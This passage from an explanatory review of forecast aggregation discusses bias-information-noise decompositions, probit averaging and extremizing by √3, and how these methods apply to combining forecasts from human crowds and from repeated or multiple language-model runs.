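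The percentages are also less precise than they look, because they divide up the score expected under the model rather than the actual score. The paper's formula and estimates give expected scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, compared with actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The expected gap between the groups is about right, but both groups were more accurate than the model predicts. Extreme forecasts may be part of the reason, because the researchers replaced forecasts of 0 with 0.01 per cent, which is −3.7 on the probit scale, and a few values like that can add a lot of variance.

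The evidence that the model can separate the components is stronger. In a pilot experiment, people predicted the moves of computer programs playing a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The researchers gave one group more rounds to study, another group rounds with random errors, and a third group rounds with errors in one direction only. The model's estimates reflected each of these changes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to AI forecasters. Two versions of a language model, trained with different scoring rules, had almost the same Brier score (0.1648 and 0.1653), but one had gained mainly in information while the other had a larger gain from noise reduction. They suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may be a good choice if its repeated forecasts will be averaged, but a poor one if someone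 will act on a single forecast.

### What different aggregates gain

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, treated each method of combining forecasts as another group of forecasters and compared it with the individuals. For untrained individuals 30 days before resolution, averaging the probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Noise reduction improved the score by about 0.07, but greater bias and less information worsened it by about 0.02. The bias comes from averaging's pull towards 50 per cent, and trimming the highest and lowest forecasts removed most of it. Averaging on the probit scale avoided most of the loss from bias and information, and did not require choosing how much to trim.

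According to Satopää and colleagues, the probit average works purely by reducing noise. This is nearly true by definition, because averaging the forecasters' probits changes neither their mean nor their covariance with Z\*, so the model's estimates of bias and information stay the same. Only the variance falls, and in the model this counts as less noise, even if the forecasters disagreed because they had different evidence. The result is good evidence that probit averaging helps, but it doesn't show why the forecasters disagreed.

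Some methods go further and try to merge the forecasters' evidence. Satopää's *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* (2021) introduced one, called the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator in the later paper, that needs no past outcomes. It takes the forecasts and a common prior, and estimates how much of the disagreement comes from different evidence and how much from noise. This is possible because well-calibrated forecasters rarely disagree sharply. If one says 99 per cent and another says 1 per cent, one of them will be wrong, and a calibrated forecaster is wrong only once in a hundred such forecasts. A crowd that often disagrees this much must be noisy. Many combinations of evidence and noise could explain any one set of forecasts, so the method averages over them, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

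The software's page on CRAN, an archive of statistical programs, has an example with five forecasts of 50, 31, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent, which average 34 per cent. With a prior of 50 per cent, the method attributes about a third of the disagreement to different evidence and the rest to noise, and returns 14 per cent. The 95 per cent credible interval is wide, from 0.2 to 28 per cent, because five forecasts give little information about the process that produced them. With an uncertain prior centred on 67 per cent, the method returns 17 per cent.

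On GJP data, this method's Brier score was about 20 per cent better than the simple average's. It reduced both noise and bias and increased information, and about half of its gain over individual forecasters came from reducing noise. The method has no term for bias, but it reduced bias because the untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of change and most of the questions resolved "no". Moving the aggregate away from 50 per cent therefore usually meant moving it down, which corrected the overestimate. This means that a default prior of 50 per cent worked partly because of the kind of question GJP asked. Using the average forecast on a question's third day as the prior gave very similar results, so the method does not depend on a prior of exactly 50 per cent. However, the researchers had no record of what forecasters believed at the start.

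Prediction markets also gained on all three components. In the tournament's second year, they reduced bias and increased information more than the Bayesian method did, and had the largest total gain of any method that needs no past outcomes. Traders can respond to evidence missing from the price, so they combine some of the information themselves. The comparison covers only one year and two markets, and the estimates fluctuate from day to day.

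### Recalibration does most of the work

The same paper measures what each component contributes to an algorithm much like GJP's, which uses decay, recalibration, and weights that favor accuracy and frequent updating. The researchers predicted each question with settings fitted to all the others, which guards against the overfitting that was a concern in the first-year tests. Recalibrating the probit average, with no decay or weights, did about as well as the full algorithm. In the full algorithm, recalibration accounted for nearly all of the bias reduction and most of the added information, while decay and weighting each accounted for about half of the noise reduction.

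Like the ACES formula, this recalibration multiplies by a fitted factor and then adds a second fitted number, which can move every forecast towards "no". Because the recalibration does more than extremize, the result does not show that extremizing alone would match the full algorithm.

Extremizing can increase information as the BIN model measures it, even though a fixed formula with a positive factor leaves the events in the same order from least to most likely. The model measures information by how strongly forecasts move with outcomes, and bolder forecasts move more. In the example of the two people with independent clues who both say 75 per cent when the right answer is 90, their average already identifies the cases where they agree, and extremizing only gives those cases a more accurate probability. This also explains why Satopää could attribute the Bayesian method's advantage over other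 aggregates almost entirely to better calibration, while part of its gain counts as information in the BIN model.

Recalibration may also have added noise at long horizons, up to 60 days before resolution, most clearly for untrained teams, which had the least data. Satopää and colleagues suggest that the formula was fitted to chance patterns rather than information. They propose keeping its two fitted parameters closer to the values that would leave forecasts unchanged, but they did not test this.

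Averaging superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as any other method, including those fitted to past outcomes, except shortly before questions resolved. The differences between the methods that need no past outcomes were small and not statistically significant. Superforecasters had less noise to remove and less unshared evidence to combine. The result supports simple averaging for similar crowds, though a small benefit from extremizing could have gone undetected.

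### Noise or different evidence

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* argued that people disagree mostly because they know different things or use them differently. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) divides forecast errors into bias and noise, but its "noise" includes differences in evidence. The BIN model separates noise from differences in evidence, and its estimates fit poorly with the first paper's argument. In the comparison with superforecasters, untrained individuals had information of 0.32 and noise of 1.02, so about three quarters of the variation in their signals was unrelated to the outcomes. For superforecasters it was about a third. Unlike the result for probit averaging, these estimates do not count useful private evidence as noise, because such evidence is correlated with the outcome. Satopää and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which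 everyone in a group has the same information, and it predicted new data almost as well as the full version.

Other results suggest that people who work alone have different evidence. The researchers formed crowds of ten that mixed members of one team with people who had worked separately. The more outsiders a crowd had, the better the Bayesian method and the probit average did compared with other averages. In crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, the Bayesian method did worse than the probit average because it still attributed some of the disagreement to different evidence. The information-overlap model predicts this pattern. However, outsiders' forecasts were also noisier than team members', so shared information was not the only difference between the crowds.

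Estimating each forecaster's bias, information and noise would help, but the BIN model gives only group averages. Individual estimates would have to describe a possible division of the evidence (two people who each hold more than half of it must share some), and Satopää and colleagues know of no practical way to enforce this for a large crowd. They also studied only questions about changes to the status quo, and the balance among bias, information and noise may differ for elections or economic statistics.

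The assumption that people are unaware of their noise matters most for extremizing. If everyone has the same evidence and takes their noisy impression of it at face value, a large crowd's probit average needs no extremizing, because the noise cancels. If it did need extremizing, that would suggest people had different evidence. But if people know how noisy they are and hedge, the average needs extremizing even when everyone has the same evidence, because averaging cancels the noise but not the hedging. For example, with a prior of 50 per cent, and information and noise both equal to 0.5, each person would be calibrated, yet the average of a large crowd would need a factor of about 2.4 on the probit scale. We cannot tell from GJP's forecasts how often this happens, but an experiment could test for it by giving everyone identical evidence and checking whether their average still needs extremizing.

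## Tests on other platforms and on AI forecasts

Metaculus, a public forecasting site founded in 2015, combines its users' forecasts with a simpler rule than GJP's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes the site's "community prediction" as a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. It has no skill weights and no extremizing. In 2021 the site ranked the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gave the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the 50th forecast then has about 5 per cent of the newest one's weight. GJP's decay also favours newer forecasts, but it depends on a forecast's age in days instead of its rank.

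Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested whether extremizing would have helped. The sample was 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, most of those on the site at the time. These are the Brier scores, on the 0 to 1 scale used throughout this section:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
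| Mean of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of log odds, pushed away from 50% by a factor near √3 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Mean of log odds, pushed away from 36% by the same factor | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Recency weighting improved the mean of the probabilities by 0.016. Switching to log odds added 0.006, and extremizing added 0.005. In GJP's first year, by contrast, extremizing had helped most. The exact extremizing factor mattered little on Metaculus, since the factors Sevilla fitted to these questions in hindsight (1.50 and 1.55) gave the same Brier scores as √3.

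The last row uses 36 per cent, the share of questions that resolved "yes", as the prior. Its lower scores support the argument for extremizing away from the prior, but Sevilla calculated the 36 per cent from the same questions, and a forecaster would have had to estimate it in advance. Checks gave weak evidence that the share was fairly stable over time.

The gain from extremizing may also not last. By one of Metaculus's own measures, its community was 22 per cent underconfident before 2020 and 4 per cent underconfident afterwards. Extremizing helps an underconfident crowd almost by definition, so a factor that suits the early years could be too high for later ones. Another forecaster refitted the factor to the latest 100 questions each time, but over about 200 recent questions the results were barely distinguishable from those of the median or the plain mean of log odds. Sevilla's sample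 combines both periods, so its scores do not show whether the gain continued after 2020.

### Where the square root of 3 comes from

Sevilla took the factor from a 2021 theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden instead of fitting it to the data. This avoids the main weakness of fitting, which is that some factor will nearly always look good in hindsight.

The theorem treats aggregation as a game against an adversary. One player chooses a rule for combining the experts' estimates. The adversary then chooses what evidence each expert has and how it relates to the truth, to make the rule do as badly as possible. The rule is judged by how close its squared error comes to that of an imaginary expert who has everyone's evidence. Among rules that multiply the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor, the factor with the best worst-case result approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number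 of experts grows.

The adversary must obey one condition, called projective substitutes. Roughly, each additional expert must add less to what the group knows as the group grows. This rules out cases such as one where two people each see one of two coins and forecast whether the coins match. Each person alone can only say 50 per cent, but together they know the answer, and no formula can recover it from their two forecasts.

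The guarantee concerns the worst case, so √3 can be too high for a crowd that shares most of its evidence and far too low for one that shares little. The theorem is useful mainly to someone who does not know how much evidence the forecasters share and has no past outcomes to learn from.

Neyman and Roughgarden also proved their result for estimates of real-valued quantities. Sevilla applied it to log odds by analogy. Neyman raised several concerns, including that it is unclear what the prior should be for a forecasting question and that squared error on log odds may be the wrong thing to minimise. He thought the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that extremizing less when the forecasts are close together could work better, because the experts then probably share more of their evidence.

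### Ten runs of the same model

A large language model can forecast the same question many times and give a different probability each time. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that combines such forecasts. Ten copies of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, each search the news separately and produce a forecast. A supervising model reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. The system replaces the average of the ten forecasts with the supervising model's new forecast only if that model has high confidence in the change.

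The last step is Platt scaling, which in general multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to past outcomes. To avoid overfitting, Alur and colleagues fix the multiplier at √3 and add nothing, so a forecast of 75 per cent becomes 87 per cent. They show that this is the same as the standard extremizing formula.

They tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws questions from prediction markets and public datasets.

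| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with √3 scaling | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

Scaling brought the largest gain. The supervisor's contribution is less certain than it looks in the table, because the plain mean of the ten runs also scored 0.1076 after the same scaling. A simpler supervisor model that merged the ten forecasts without new searches scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues found that such models give too much weight to outliers.

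The system's lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Only the system's forecasts had been extremized, but the system still did better when the researchers extremized the superforecasters' median by the factor that suited it best, 1.72. That factor is surprisingly high, given that GJP's elite teams often needed little or no extremizing, though it too was chosen in hindsight.

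All of these questions had already resolved, so a search could turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 per cent of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they replaced the forecast with 50 per cent on every question with five or more suspicious results, the Brier score worsened by about half a per cent. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price at 0.1106. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

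Alur and colleagues attribute the gain from scaling to the models' hedging. In one example, o3 estimated a 98 per cent chance that a swimming record set 14 years earlier would survive another month, then subtracted one percentage point for unknown risks. Alur and colleagues suspect that models learn this caution from training on human ratings of their answers.

Ten runs of one model also come close to testing whether averages need extremizing because of hedging or because of unshared evidence. The runs have the same training and differ only in their searches and in chance. If their forecasts had all correctly reflected the same evidence, their average would have needed little extremizing, but the best extremizing factor in hindsight was 2.27. This suggests that hedging was the main reason, although only a test that gave every run the same articles could confirm it.

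### When the same correction failed

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the √3 correction again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, and it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Rohan Alur also worked on the AIA Forecaster paper, and both papers used ForecastBench, but their tests differed in several ways.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
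| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Forecast that they scaled | Mean of ten runs | One run |
| Score before scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Score after scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |
| Mean of ten runs, not scaled | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |

The scores before scaling are not a fair comparison of the two models. The questions differ, and in Yuan and colleagues' final score, the 243 market questions together count as much as the 1,344 dataset questions.

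Noise is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Multiplying log odds by √3 triples the variance of any random error in them. Averaging ten runs first removes most of the error that varies from run to run, leaving much less to magnify. The noise also seems to have been larger in the second test. By the identity for squared errors, the gap between the scores of a typical run and the mean reflects how far the runs were from their mean. That gap was 0.004 for o3 and 0.010 for GPT-5.1, or typical distances of about 6 and 10 percentage points.

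The two models' original forecasts may also have differed in how cautious they were. Yuan and colleagues report no calibration curve, but shrinking every forecast slightly towards zero improved the Brier score by 1.2 per cent. This can only happen if events with higher forecasts happened less often than GPT-5.1 predicted, and extremizing raises any forecast above 50 per cent even further. The forecasts were too high even though the instructions to GPT-5.1 had warned that the scoring would penalise overconfidence.

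Neither paper tests why the results differ, so both explanations are inferences. A simple first test would be to scale the mean of GPT-5.1's ten runs. If that helped, noise in the single run would probably explain the difference. Otherwise, GPT-5.1 probably needed less extremizing than o3, at least on these questions.

The correction also made related forecasts less consistent. If a model's separate forecasts for an event and its opposite are 60 and 50 per cent, they total 110 per cent. Scaling raises the 60 to 67 and leaves the 50 unchanged, so the total rises to 117. Across the test questions, the squared error in such totals rose by 61 per cent. This is the problem Mennen objected to, and it was worse here because the original forecasts did not add up to 100 per cent either.

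Yuan and colleagues had more success with a small language model that they trained to revise the forecasts for a group of related questions together, using the reasoning behind each one. It scored 0.1375, which was not significantly better than the ten-run mean (p = 0.21). The clearer benefit was that it removed most of the inconsistencies. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model scored worse, at 0.1476.

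### Combining different models

Averaging repeated runs of one model cannot remove mistakes that it makes every time. Using several models should help more, but only if they make different mistakes. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching the web, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate and unbiased models would reduce the squared error by only about 15 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be more than half.

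This correlation overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every error includes chance that no forecaster could predict. Two forecasters who always gave the true probability would therefore have identical errors. But all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so some of the shared error was avoidable.

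Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked how to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 Metaculus questions, they tested all 101 combinations with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best team took two forecasts from an open model that they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best team without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower, while removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1.

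Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so similar that either could largely replace the other. The differences between teams are small for a sample of 113 questions, and Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same questions without calculating confidence intervals. They consider the ranking more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. The general point that differences between forecasts improve an average has firmer support, because it follows from the same identity that explains why averaging works.

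Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 ForecastBench questions that all its members had answered. They fitted the weights for each pair on half the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, a weighted sum of two weaker models' probabilities did at least as well as the group's best model. A weighted sum of log odds did so in 8. Larger teams added little: teams of three succeeded in 12 groups, and teams of four or five in 11.

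The researchers picked the winning pairs by their scores on the test questions, so the results from the 11 groups show that good pairs existed but don't show that anyone could have identified them in advance. With fitted weights on probabilities, 28 per cent of all eligible pairs matched the best model, compared with 6 per cent with a simple average. Peng and colleagues also describe Igor Douven's 2026 study of fifteen language models, in which fitted methods again beat the classical averages.

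When the two fitted weights on log odds add up to 1, they give an ordinary weighted average. A higher total extremizes that average, and a lower one pulls it towards 50 per cent. In the best log-odds pair of each group, the totals ranged from 0.76 to 1.58, and seven of the 16 were below 1. In a second set of nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, all the totals were between 0.65 and 0.85. The best fit therefore often pulled the average towards 50 per cent, and never extremized it by a factor as high as √3. Most of these pairs used a single configuration of each model, so their averages still contained much of the noise that ten runs would have removed.

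Weighting probabilities may have done better because weights that add up to less than 1 lower every forecast. In the five groups where this method won most clearly, the best pair's weights added up to only 0.66 to 0.79. A weighted sum of log odds with no added constant cannot lower every forecast, because when both models are on the same side of 50 per cent, it can only move their forecasts towards or away from 50 per cent. If the models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", as Spiro's did, much of the gain may have come from correcting that bias. But correction alone was not enough. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately, with a constant included, the best of them matched the group's best model in 7 of the 16 groups and the best pair in only 2.
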